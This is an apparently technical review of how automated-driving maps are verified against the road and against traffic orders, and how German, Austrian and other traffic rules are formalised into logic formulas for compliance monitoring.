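Their evaluator was the fastest even though they wrote it in Python and the other tools are mostly in C and C++. It has less to compute because it only tries the elements in the map, while a solver for satisfiability modulo theories searches for values that would make a formula true. Even the 14 hours that description logic needed would be acceptable for a check in an office. Speed matters more for Maierhofer and colleagues' next goal, checking maps that their research vehicle generates from its sensors as it drives.

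### What a repair can hide

The program repaired all 624 failing maps, but none of its repairs compares the map with the real road. Suppose a 30 km/h sign stands beside a service road, and the map has its position right but attaches it to the main road 25 metres away. The sign fails the 10-metre condition, so the repair function moves it close to the main road's lanelet. The map then passes, although it now has the sign's position wrong as well as the road it belongs to.

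Averaging has a similar effect. The file stores the painted line between two neighbouring lanes twice, once for each lane. If one copy is accurate and the other is 40 centimetres off, the program replaces both with their mean, which is 20 centimetres from the paint. After this repair, a monitor for the rule against crossing a solid line uses the wrong position for both lanes instead of just one.

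Some repairs delete data. For example, if a lanelet lists a successor that is not in the file, the program removes the reference. This is correct if the reference was a typing error, but if a conversion program lost the next lanelet, the repaired map wrongly shows the road ending there.

The error list is therefore worth keeping, and Maierhofer and colleagues return it so that users can find the cause of each error. Renumbering an element with a duplicate ID is harmless, but moving a sign or a line is a guess about the street, and somebody should check that guess before a legal rule depends on it.

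A map can also meet every condition and still be wrong. For example, if all the lanelets of a one-way street point the wrong way, they still connect to one another correctly.

Newer work extends these checks to other stages of map production. In *LLM-Assisted Tool for Joint Generation of Formulas and Functions in Rule-Based Verification*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to help write the rules that check a map after it is converted from one format to another. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) builds the checks into the generation of maps from geographic data. "Reference-free" means the check needs no second map for comparison. Without one, the check is easier to run but cannot detect a one-way street mapped in the wrong direction.

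### The map against the road

Roads change after surveyors map them. Maierhofer and colleagues say that maps need regular comparison with the road, and cite as evidence a 2018 study by Pauls and co-authors that followed changes to a map over several years. They also cite Plachetka and co-authors, who proposed terms and metrics for deviations between map and road in 2020.

Most of the comparison now happens on vehicles. The software estimates the car's position, selects the map elements that the sensors should be able to detect from there, and compares them with what the sensors do detect. If the map has a sign and the camera finds none, somebody may have removed the sign, or a lorry may be blocking the camera's view. If the camera finds a line that isn't on the map, it may be a new line or a strip of fresh tar.

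An error in the car's estimated position or heading looks like a change in the road. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, a marking 40 metres ahead appears 70 centimetres to one side of its true place. Roadworks can shift a lane by about as much. The reverse mistake is also possible, because many cars find their position by matching lane lines with the map. If a road crew repaints all the lines half a metre to the left, the software may treat the lines as unmoved and place the car half a metre too far to the right.

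*RTMap* (2025) addresses this problem with a system that builds and updates a map from repeated drives. Its tests add artificial errors to the car's position, unlike the usual tests of online mapping. For change detection it uses TbV, a dataset with over 200 driving scenarios in which the road had changed since the map was made. There are too few real changes to train on, so the training data also include deliberately altered maps. Deleting a pedestrian crossing from the map, for example, makes an existing crossing look new. These artificial changes are tidier than real ones, which often leave the old paint half visible.

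TbV's task is to classify each case as changed or unchanged, and the main score averages the accuracy on changed cases with the accuracy on unchanged ones. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it is a poor guide to how useful the alarms would be in service, where most of the road is unchanged. For example, a hypothetical detector might be right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of case. In a network of 100,000 road sections of which 100 have changed, it would flag 90 of the changed sections and 9,990 of the unchanged ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

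Repeated drives help a great deal. If the system reports a change only after three drives have each flagged the same section, and the errors are independent, it reports 73 real changes and about 100 false ones. But the errors are often not independent. The hedge in *Coombes*, for example, would have hidden the speed-limit sign from every car that passed that summer.

Once a change is found, the map also has to be updated. *SceneEdited* (2025) observes that most methods stop before this step. It provides a city-scale dataset for the step, in which software has to edit a three-dimensional map using camera images. The map is a point cloud, a large set of measured points on the ground and surrounding surfaces. Lanes and signs belong to a separate vector layer. TbV covers changes to lanes and crossings, but not to the point cloud.

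For traffic rules, the vector layer matters more than the point cloud. When a crew replaces a "50" plate with a "30" plate on the same post, the law changes but the shape of the scene stays the same. Felling a tree alters the scene without affecting the law. A point cloud would still be useful for a case like *Coombes* because it can include the hedge. Software could then calculate how far away a driver can first see the sign, which it couldn't do from a list of lanes and signs.

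Map makers could save surveying costs by using road authorities' own records of what they built. For *Digital twin use cases*, a report for the Conference of European Directors of Roads, Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen (2025) interviewed map providers about this idea and found that they were worried about the quality of the authorities' data. Soni and colleagues recommend common standards for naming objects, and a feedback loop in which vehicles report differences between the data and the road. Even tidy records need this feedback, because a design file describes the road that the engineers intended to build, which may differ from the one that was built.

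### Do the signs express the order?

A camera can confirm that a 30 km/h sign stands beside the road, but not that anyone had the authority to put it there. In *Inconsistency Management for Traffic Regulations*, Beck, Eiter and Krennwallner (2012) wrote a formal check of whether signs are backed by legal orders, based on Austrian law. An order describes a "measure", such as a limit of 30 km/h between two points, which takes legal effect as soon as its signs are up. A map of Austrian roads therefore needs to include the date the signs went up as well as the date of the order.

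Beck and colleagues represent the streets as a graph. Measures belong to edges, since a limit covers a stretch of road, and signs belong to vertices, since a sign stands at a point. To compare the two, the program translates both into "effects", which are restrictions on edges. If M is the set of measures, S the set of signs and F the translation, the signs express the order when

F(M) = F(S)

Measures are easy to translate, because a 30 km/h measure on an edge becomes a 30 km/h limit on that edge. Signs are harder, because a start sign applies along the lane in the direction of travel until an end sign or a junction. It still applies past the junction if there is another start sign on the far side, or if no traffic can turn in from the side and there is no end sign or different limit.

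The main example is a T-junction. A 30 km/h measure covers the road from v₂, before the junction, to y₂, after it. Traffic from the side road turns right and joins at y₁. The road should have a start sign at v₂, a second one at y₁ for drivers from the side road, and an end sign at y₂. The table shows what happens if the sign at y₁ is missing.

| Stretch | Limit under the measure | Limit from all three signs | Limit without the sign at y₁ |
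|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ to the junction | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Across the junction to y₁ | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| y₁ to y₂ | 30 | 30 | None |

The program reports two conflicts. The limit stops at y₁ without an end sign, and the end sign at y₂ has no limit to end. The program can also produce a diagnosis, which is a smallest set of signs and measures that is enough to cause the conflict. The diagnosis is the start sign at v₂ for the first conflict and the end sign at y₂ for the second. Both signs are in the right place and the fault is a missing third sign, so a user who treated the diagnosis as a list of mistakes would wrongly take down both.

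The obvious way to remove the conflicts is to put up the missing sign. Banning the right turn from the side road would also work, because then nobody reaches y₁ without passing the sign at v₂, but no measure bans that turn. Beck and colleagues therefore define a "strict" repair as one after which the signs and measures have the same effects, which rules out the turn ban.

The comparison of effects would catch a small error in the paper. The figure and the description put the first start sign at v₂, but the formal list of signs puts it at v₁, one vertex earlier. With that list, the signs would impose 30 km/h on a stretch that the measure does not cover. Clerks who enter signs into a database will make the same kind of mistake.

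Even when the signs match the measures, they can make no sense together. In another of their examples, four junctions around a block each have a mandatory left turn. Every sign could have a valid order behind it, yet a driver who obeys them all goes round the block forever. The program detects this with a separate rule for places that drivers can enter but not leave.

Beck and colleagues tested their program only on synthetic scenarios, while an industrial project was still collecting real street data. They show how to define and run the comparison, but not how many real signs lack an order. The comparison also requires two independent records. Their program can generate a list of signs from the measures, which is useful for planning, but that list will always match the measures, so someone has to record the signs actually on the street.

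### Orders that software can read

Beck and colleagues assume that somebody has already turned each order into labels on a graph, which is a lot of work if the orders are on paper. Soni and colleagues report that Sweden's collection has about 240,000 orders, which authorities must deliver as PDF files. If each took a clerk five minutes, entering them all would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve working years. Several governments are trying to publish orders as data from the start.

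**United States.** Garrett, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving Systems Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information*, set out a plan for a national database of traffic laws that developers of automated vehicles could query. The main obstacle they describe is that states and local authorities record their regulations in different formats and structures. The plan, published by the Federal Highway Administration and based on research from 2020 and 2021, is not binding.

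The Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (2021) reports a prototype demonstrated in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car sends its location to a database of traffic regulations and receives the ones that apply there, such as stopping at a stop sign. Software converts these regulations and the car's intended manoeuvre into vectors (lists of numbers) and uses them to decide whether the manoeuvre is legal. If it is not, the car plans a different one. The agency chose two scenarios, turning right on red and using the left lane of a freeway.

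For the demonstration, the Federal Highway Administration's team linked real-world coordinates to places in the simulated town. This was a reasonable way to test whether a car can fetch and use a regulation. But it could not test whether the database has the right regulation for a street, because the simulated town has no laws except those the team entered.

**Europe and ISO.** The international standards body ISO is developing a series, ISO 24315, for the "management of electronic transport regulations", or METR. Soni and colleagues described it as unfinished in July 2025. Under METR, a regulator makes the order, a translator converts it into machine-readable form, a collector gathers the translations for an area, and a disseminator passes them on to vehicles and other users. METR also covers rules that change at short notice, such as variable speed limits and lane closures. Authorities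 can exchange the regulations in an existing European data format, described in DATEX II's *Traffic Regulation*.

In this design the translator is a new source of error, since even a clear order from a regulator can be mistranslated. METR provides for reports from the road, and a report that an electronic rule disagrees with a physical sign goes to the translator, who can correct the rule if it is wrong. If the sign has fallen over, the report has to reach the people who maintain the road.

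Soni and colleagues also asked road authorities which rules they wanted in digital form first. Speed limits, road markings, one-way and no-entry rules, and rules that change at short notice ranked highest, and roadworks were in the next group. The sample was small, with five organisations at a workshop and seven questionnaire replies. They expect physical signs to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, partly because human drivers will share the road with automated vehicles. So some road users will get a rule from a sign and others will get it from digital data, and the two versions can conflict.

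**United Kingdom.** Britain has come closest to a legal duty, but its start date has slipped repeatedly. Soni and colleagues expected all orders to be digital by summer 2025. In an industry letter quoted in TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, signatories complained that the start had moved from July 2025 to October and was slipping towards 2026. By 1 December 2025 the government's service for digital traffic regulation orders was in public beta, after a private trial with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025).

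The legal basis is section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The section lets ministers require authorities to supply data about their orders, but imposing that requirement takes further regulations. As of 29 September 2026, those regulations had yet to go before Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay, which sells software for this purpose and so has an interest in making the matter seem urgent, also reports that councils will have roughly twelve weeks to comply after the regulations pass and that each English highway authority will receive £37,000 towards the cost.

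The duty will apply to new orders, so a speed limit from 1995 may be missing from the service until someone changes it or the council chooses to digitise its old orders. According to the Department for Transport, the new power covers orders and notices made under six sections of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, including those for temporary restrictions and for speed limits on particular roads. Limits that need no order may never appear, such as the 30 mph limit in *Humber*, which comes from the Act itself and applied because the road had street lamps.

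Beck and colleagues' program treats anything missing from its records as false, which is sensible if the records are complete. Because of these gaps in the British data, it would wrongly report that thousands of valid signs have no legal basis. A checker should report "no order found" for such a sign and leave a person to look in the paper files.

### One roadworks order, from the office to the map

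Suppose a road has an ordinary limit of 50 km/h, and a contractor will repair a drain beside the northbound lane. The authority wants a temporary limit of 30 km/h for northbound traffic from kilometre 4.2 to kilometre 4.6, from 07:00 on Monday 2 March 2026 to 18:00 on Friday 13 March. Each step in getting this limit into the map can introduce an error.

| Step | Possible error | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
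| Order | The clerk reuses an old text and writes "southbound" | Compare the order with the plan for the works |
| Digital copy | Someone enters 2 March as 3 February | Compare the copy with the order |
| Signs | The contractor puts the start sign at kilometre 4.1 | Record the sign's position and compare its effect with the order |
| Map | The limit appears late and stays too long | Compare the map with the road and with the order's dates |

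If the clerk mistakenly writes "southbound" in the order, every later check against the order will count "southbound" as correct. The digital copy will match the order, and so will the signs if the contractor follows it. Only someone who knows where the drain is can tell that the order is wrong.

The digital copy of a traffic order can have the wrong start date and still pass a software check. The date 02/03/2026 is 2 March in Europe and 3 February in the United States. If an order due to start on 2 March were recorded as starting on 3 February, a car that relied on the data would slow to 30 for nearly four weeks before the work began. The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* requires every order that an authority has made to include exactly one date on which it comes into force. Software can easily check that the date is there, but 3 February would pass because it is a valid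 date. Transport Network's *Digital TROs confirmed* reported that the government would specify compulsory data fields for "completeness and consistency", but a record with the wrong date can still be complete and consistent.

Signs can go up in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Suppose a limit should start at kilometre 4.2, but a digger is parked there, so the contractor puts the start sign at kilometre 4.1. For 100 metres, drivers see a limit that nobody ordered, much as they did in *Wawrzynczyk*. Beck and colleagues' comparison would find the extra stretch only if the database contains the sign's actual position rather than the planned one. If the signs go up a day late, the limit also starts a day late under Austrian law as Beck and colleagues describe it, whatever date is in the file. The Department for Transport is adding live reporting of temporary orders to its service, which could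 help with late changes like this.

A survey vehicle detects the new sign on 4 March, and the map company publishes the change at the start of 9 March. The next survey vehicle finds no sign on 27 March, and the company removes the limit from the map that day. The map has shown the temporary limit for eighteen days, but the limit was in force on fewer than five of them. A consistency check would have passed the map throughout, because a 30 km/h limit on a 50 km/h road doesn't contradict anything else in the map.

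If a car drives north at 45 km/h on 4 March, a monitor with a map based on the signs reports a violation at kilometre 4.15, but a monitor with a map based on the order does not. At kilometre 4.5, both report a violation, but a monitor with the company's published map does not, because the update is still five days away. All three apply the same formula correctly to the same trace. To interpret their reports, an engineer needs to know which version of the map each monitor used and whether its speed limit came from a sign or an order.

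## Turn the legal text into precise rules

A correct map gives software the positions of lanes, lines and signs. Traffic law is written for drivers and judges, so someone still has to interpret it and decide what the software should measure. Much of the published work covers German motorways, where the rules are simpler because there are no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic.

### Which text to start from

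The most general text is the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, chose it because many countries have ratified it, so one set of formulas could serve them all. They selected five of its motorway rules, which require a driver to avoid damage, keep to the rightmost lane except to overtake, adapt speed to conditions, leave room for an emergency stop, and brake only for safety reasons.

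The disadvantage is that the Convention is less concrete than national law and therefore harder to formalise, as *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) notes. For example, German law tells drivers to merge in turn where a lane ends (the "zipper merge"), but the Convention has no such rule. Cars have to follow national rules in any case. *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) cites UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which requires a system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates.

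An official handbook, such as the California one that Karimi and Duggirala encoded, is easier to turn into formulas than the statute because it simplifies the law for learners. This simplification also makes it a weaker authority. If the handbook leaves out an exception in the statute, a court will apply the statute.

Germany's Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), which the federal government issues under the Road Traffic Act, contains the rules that drivers learn but leaves basic words such as "overtaking" undefined. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) define overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues instead follow a 1968 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, under which passing alone counts as overtaking. If a car in the right-hand lane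 passes a slower car on its left without changing lane, it has overtaken on the wrong side under the second definition but has not overtaken under the first.

Borges, Wüst and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, accept a rule from case law if no decision contradicts it and either a court of the highest rank or at least two decisions have stated it. They also use legal commentaries, books that explain a statute section by section. Six of the nine motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues publish cite a commentary as well as the StVO.

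### From a provision to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues divide the work into four steps: extract the rule from the legal sources, state it concretely in ordinary language, define the predicates, and write the formula. Esterle and colleagues' rule about speed when overtaking shows that every step involves legal decisions.

Section 5(2) of the StVO allows drivers to overtake only "at a speed substantially higher than that of the vehicle to be overtaken". Extracting a rule from this provision includes searching for court rulings on it. Esterle and colleagues found a 2009 decision of the higher regional court in Zweibrücken that requires trucks to drive at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle they overtake.

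The second step replaces "substantially higher" with a number. Esterle and colleagues had no other figure, so they applied the 10 km/h from the truck ruling to cars. The rule becomes "while passing, a car must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it passes". Maierhofer and colleagues keep this step in ordinary language so that lawyers can check the result without reading logic. A lawyer might well object to applying a truck ruling to cars, and this step is the right time to raise that objection.

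The third step defines the predicates, in this case "behind", "left of", "in front of" and "has the speed advantage". Their definitions can change the meaning of the rule, even though they look like plain geometry. In an earlier definition, Esterle and colleagues let the areas for "behind", "left" and "in front" partly overlap, which changed the rule's meaning from overtaking to passing.

The last step combines the predicates:

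G( passes(i, j) → speed_adv(i, j) U in_front(i, j) )

Here passes(i, j) means that car i is behind car j, then to its left, then in front of it. The formula requires the speed advantage at every moment until i is in front. If a driver passes 15 km/h faster than the other car but slows for one second to 8 km/h faster, the drive violates the formula. A judge, however, could read "at a speed substantially higher" as describing the manoeuvre as a whole.

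**Exceptions.** Esterle and colleagues split each rule into a premise, which says when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which says what the driver must do. They then add the negation of each exception to the premise. The ban on passing on the right applies when

¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway)

The bracket is needed because traffic on the right may go faster in built-up areas, except on motorways. Without it, the ban would apply on every motorway under the usual order of operations, including in acceleration lanes, where the StVO allows drivers to go faster than traffic on the main carriageway.

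The legal analysis also lists an exception for deceleration lanes beside slow or stationary traffic, but the formula has no term for it. The formula therefore excuses a driver in such a lane only if the traffic is "dense", which means eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. In a single-lane queue with cars 10 metres apart, only about four are within that distance, so the monitor will report a violation even though the StVO allows what the driver did.

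**"As soon as possible".** Under section 5(4), a driver who has overtaken must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote this as

G( merging ↔ safe_to_return )

The double arrow requires the car to start merging at the exact moment it becomes safe. After a simulated car failed this test, it was checked against a weaker formula with a single arrow, merging → safe_to_return, and passed. But a car that stays in the left lane for the next 20 kilometres also satisfies the weaker formula, because it never merges. A time limit would restore the duty to return, but someone would have to choose the number of seconds.

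**Logic errors.** A formula can be wrong even if lawyers have approved the ordinary-language version of the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of "unnecessary braking" has the form "if the car is decelerating, then it is doing so abruptly without a reason". It should be "the car is decelerating, and is doing so abruptly without a reason". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so under the printed definition a car at a steady speed counts as braking unnecessarily. The program they ran on recorded traffic evidently used the intended version.

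Rizaldi and colleagues call translating the legal text into logic "codification" and defining the predicates "concretisation", and they consider concretisation harder. The table shows some of the numbers that concretisation has produced.

| Legal idea | Measurable condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed, with no slow vehicle ahead | Maierhofer and colleagues |
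| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| Dense traffic | At least eight vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |
| Substantially higher speed | 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |

Only the last number comes from a court ruling, and that ruling was about trucks. Maierhofer and colleagues list their values as "user-defined parameters". These are reasonable starting values for research, but a developer who copies them into a compliance test should know that nobody has shown that they match what the law requires.

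### A sufficient distance, in metres

The German "sufficient distance" rule is section 4(1) of the StVO, and it applies only "as a rule". In shorter notation, the safe-distance formula given earlier is

d = v² / (2a) − v_o² / (2a_o) + v·t

where the subscript o marks the car in front and t is the follower's reaction time. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres per second. If both cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, the first two terms cancel and only v·t remains. Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives 9 metres, or about two car lengths. Esterle and colleagues use one second, which gives 30 metres.

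The table shows how other assumptions change the result for a follower at 108 km/h.

| Assumption | Distance for 0.3 s | Distance for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, equal braking | 9.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Equal speeds, follower brakes at 10 m/s² and leader at 10.5 | 11.1 m | 32.1 m |
| Leader at 90 km/h, both brake at 8 m/s² | 26.2 m | 47.2 m |
| Leader at 90 km/h, both brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 43.4 m | 64.4 m |

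The second row uses Maierhofer and colleagues' own braking values, so their rule actually demands 11.1 metres rather than 9.

German law sets no fixed value for the distance, according to the legal analysis that Rizaldi and colleagues wrote with legal researchers from Würzburg. The following vehicle must be able to stop behind the one in front after an unexpected emergency braking. The distance this requires depends on the road surface, both speeds and, for human drivers, the response time. If the two vehicles have equal speeds and equal braking, however, the road surface drops out of the formula, which then gives the same 9 or 30 metres on dry asphalt and on ice. It would be unwise to rely on this, because two cars rarely lose exactly the same amount of grip.

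The rule has to use the reaction time of the driver being checked. A computer that starts braking within 0.3 seconds may satisfy the legal test at 12 metres, but a human who needs a second would hit the car in front from that distance. A monitor set to 0.3 seconds would wrongly classify the human's gap as legal.

The formula compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then. Suppose a car at 90 km/h follows one at 72 km/h. The leader brakes at 4 m/s², and one second later the follower brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 14.1 metres. If the gap is 15 metres, the follower's calculated stopping point is about a metre behind the leader's, but the follower hits the leader about 2.2 seconds after the leader starts to brake.

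Rizaldi and colleagues handle this case with a second expression, which gives 17.1 metres here. They used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that their checker uses the right expression. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder than the one behind.

A driver can lose the safe distance through no fault of their own when another car cuts in. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore suspend the safe-distance rule for three seconds from the start of the cut-in. The StVO provision does not mention cutting in or three seconds, but the words "as a rule" leave room for such an exception.

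### When the wording leaves a case open

The phrase "as a rule" has open texture because no list of exceptions to it can be complete. Westhofen and colleagues worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise the StVO's rules for motorway driving. They wrote many rules in two versions, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect definite violation.

The distance rule doesn't apply to vehicles driving in a convoy. It also might not apply to cars setting off after waiting in traffic, but it is unclear exactly when such a start ends. In the paper's example, the compliance version exempts only convoys, and the violation version considers only vehicles outside a convoy that are faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h). The table shows the results for two cars that are too close together.

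| Situation | Certainly compliant? | Certainly a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| In a convoy | Yes | No |
| Not in a convoy, 54 km/h | No | Yes |
| Not in a convoy, 29 km/h | No | No |

The last case is undecided, and a lawyer can look at it. Calling it undecided avoids a yes-or-no verdict that the formal rules can't support, and shows where those rules need more work. Westhofen and colleagues worked on formalising 111 rules and could complete 62 per cent of them, or about 69. The rest depend on terms that they could define only partly or not at all.

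A car on the road, however, can't wait for a lawyer to decide whether a manoeuvre is lawful. Its planning software could treat undecided manoeuvres as forbidden, but only if some other manoeuvre is clearly lawful.

Even a complete definition can fail if engineers and lawyers understand its words differently. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. If C(s) is the set of things that a word s refers to, the two sides agree when

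C_lawyer(s) = C_software(s)

for every word they share. A lawyer may count a rail vehicle as a vehicle, while the engineer who trained the car's camera software used only images of road vehicles. The car may then come too close to a tram although the distance formula is correct. Their remedy is to start from a small set of words that everyone understands in the same way and define all the others from these.

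They do not expect the software to agree perfectly with a legal expert. Their practical aim is for it to call a drive lawful only when the expert would. Software that never calls any drive lawful would meet this standard, so developers also need to count how often the software rejects drives that the expert would accept.

### What courts have added to a solid white line

Under the StVO, drivers must not cross or straddle Sign 295, the solid white line, and where it separates them from oncoming traffic they must keep to the right of it. To find out how courts had interpreted this, legal experts working with Borges and colleagues searched two legal databases and a 141-volume collection of traffic cases that begins in 1949. They found 173 decisions about the sign, of which 35 stated a legal rule.

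Three to five experts then examined each relevant passage. One proposed an "if … then" version of the rule, and the others agreed or suggested different wording. If they still disagreed after discussion, they voted. The paper reports 21 rules from court decisions in one place and 16 in another. Legal commentaries added four rules that were not in the decisions. Zin and colleagues later published a list of twenty rules, which they used to test machine translation into logic.

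| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A parked vehicle is in the way | The driver may cross the line to pass it if this endangers nobody |
| A vehicle ahead is waiting to turn left | The driver must not cross the line to overtake it |
| The vehicle's body or cargo sticks out | Neither may protrude over a centre line |
| Properly stowed cargo would endanger traffic on the right | The cargo may protrude over the line if this does not endanger oncoming traffic |
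| The line marks the edge of the carriageway | The driver may cross it |
| The line marks the left-hand edge | The driver must not cross it to park on the verge |
| The driver wants to stop | There must be at least 3 metres between the vehicle and the line, and other traffic must be able to pass |

A formula that forbids crossing any solid line would wrongly report a violation when a driver lawfully crosses an edge line. The map therefore has to record each line's purpose, or at least let software infer it from whether there is another lane on the far side.

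The parked car and the car waiting to turn left are both stationary and in the way. If the predicate is only "stationary vehicle ahead", the formula will treat them alike and give the wrong answer for one of them. In a 1960 decision that Borges and colleagues quote, the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that an obstacle that arises only for a short moment does not justify crossing the line. The quoted passage gives no limit in seconds.

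The cargo rules are difficult for a different reason. Rizaldi and colleagues, for instance, represent each vehicle in a trace as a rectangle. A rectangle based on the manufacturer's dimensions leaves out a ladder that sticks out of the side. Even if the outline is accurate, applying the exception requires comparing the danger to traffic on the right with the danger to oncoming traffic.

Some court-derived rules only establish what drivers may expect of others, so no trace can violate them and a monitor has no violations to report. In 1987, for example, the Federal Court of Justice held that a driver may rely on not being overtaken where the lane is too narrow for anyone to pass without crossing a solid line. This rule matters for deciding who is to blame after a collision, and for what a car's planning software may assume about the cars behind it.

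### Exceptions, priorities and conflicting duties

A formula for the solid line with two of the exceptions might look like this:

G( solid(l) ∧ crosses(c, l) → edge(l) ∨ (passes_parked(c) ∧ ¬endangers(c)) )

The formula allows a driver to cross a left-hand edge line and park on the verge, which the courts forbid. Adding an exception to the edge-line exception would fix this. But every new ruling requires another edit to the same formula, and after a few edits a lawyer will struggle to check it.

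*Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) distinguishes violations of a rule from exceptions, where the rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it. Its formula for a red light requires a car either to stop before the line or to cross it when a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind the car.

This formula needs more conditions before it can serve as a legal test. A driver could satisfy it by crossing the whole junction at full speed in front of the ambulance, although the purpose is only to make room. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, as Rizaldi and Althoff summarise it, exempts the priority vehicle itself from the traffic rules. That exemption does not settle what the car in front may legally do, which must be decided first.

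Rizaldi and Althoff treat the priority vehicle's exemption as a "metarule", a rule about other rules. Ordinary vehicles must satisfy all five motorway rules they define, while priority vehicles must satisfy only the first, avoiding damage. This keeps the exemption out of the individual formulas. The metarule works well here because the exemption covers all but one of the rules, but it would not help with the exceptions for solid lines, because those concern a single rule.

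**Defeasible deontic logic** is a more general method. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. For the solid line, one could write:

- r₁: solid line ⇒ crossing is forbidden
- r₂: solid line at the edge of the carriageway ⇒ crossing is permitted
- r₃: left-hand edge line, driver wants to park on the verge ⇒ crossing is forbidden
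- r₃ > r₂ > r₁

When a court recognises another exception, the rule writer adds and ranks a new rule without changing the older ones. In *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) apply this logic to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. They identify the basic statements, mark each norm as an obligation, prohibition or permission, find the "if … then" structure, and then write the rules, all by hand. The ranking handles exceptions, but phrases in the Queensland rules such as "can safely overtake" still need definitions.

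Rizaldi and Althoff decided against deontic logic because they wanted a specification to test vehicles against. They consider deontic logic better suited to proving that one legal statement follows from others. A program can combine the two purposes by first working out which rules apply in a situation and then using temporal logic to check whether the car obeyed them.

**Rulebooks**, which Censi and co-authors proposed in 2019, instead rank rules to help the car choose a plan. Each plan is scored on how badly it breaks each rule, and the car chooses the plan whose violations are least serious under the ranking. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by swerving across a solid line into an empty lane. If avoiding a collision ranks above not crossing the line, the car swerves. The rulebook still records a violation of the line rule, though a court might well find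 the swerve lawful.

The ranking of rules in a rulebook needs a justification. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, doubt that one rulebook can suit every scenario. Later work selects a rulebook according to the situation, but that selection also depends on assumptions that should be documented.

Sometimes the law does not rank two conflicting rules. Section 18(3) of the StVO gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way. Where a lane ends, section 7(4) requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in, one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO makes neither rule an exception to the other, and they call for an amendment. If a driver in the continuing lane refuses to give way, the merging driver may not force the merge. If they collide during a zipper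 merge, both often bear part of the blame. A formal ranking would let one rule fully override the other, so it could not reproduce this shared blame.

Some parts of the formal rules are easier to reuse in another country than others. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that their formulas would need only minor changes for left-hand traffic, and predicates such as "in the same lane" should work anywhere. But exceptions, and numbers that come from court rulings, have no authority abroad. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that rulebook priorities would also have to change from one nation to another. A developer can therefore reuse much of the code in each new country but has to repeat the legal research.

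### Should anyone fix a vague norm in advance?

Legislators often choose vague words deliberately. Zin and colleagues give "reasonable distance" and "due care" as examples of wording that lets courts adapt a rule to different circumstances. A programmer who replaces such a term with a number decides in advance what the law leaves to be judged case by case. Salem and colleagues cite German legal writing that questions whether direct translations of the StVO into logic are valid. Their own objection, from safety engineering, is that translating vague rules into mathematics requires assumptions that are no longer visible in the finished formula.

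Maierhofer and colleagues see less reason to keep the vagueness. They argue that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases despite a lack of evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the traffic around it. This is a good argument for making distances and speeds precise, since courts otherwise have to reconstruct them from witnesses and skid marks, but it is weaker for a term like "danger". A perfect recording of a car crossing a solid line to pass a parked van shows how close the oncoming traffic was, but not how much risk the law accepts in passing the van.

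A car that follows another car has to keep some distance, so its software contains a number or a way of calculating one, whether or not anybody has compared it with the law. Writing the number down at least lets a lawyer object to it. A company that chooses 30 metres for its own cars is setting an operating rule, which it can make stricter whenever it likes. But if it claims that "sufficient distance" means 30 metres, it is interpreting the law, and a court can reject that interpretation.

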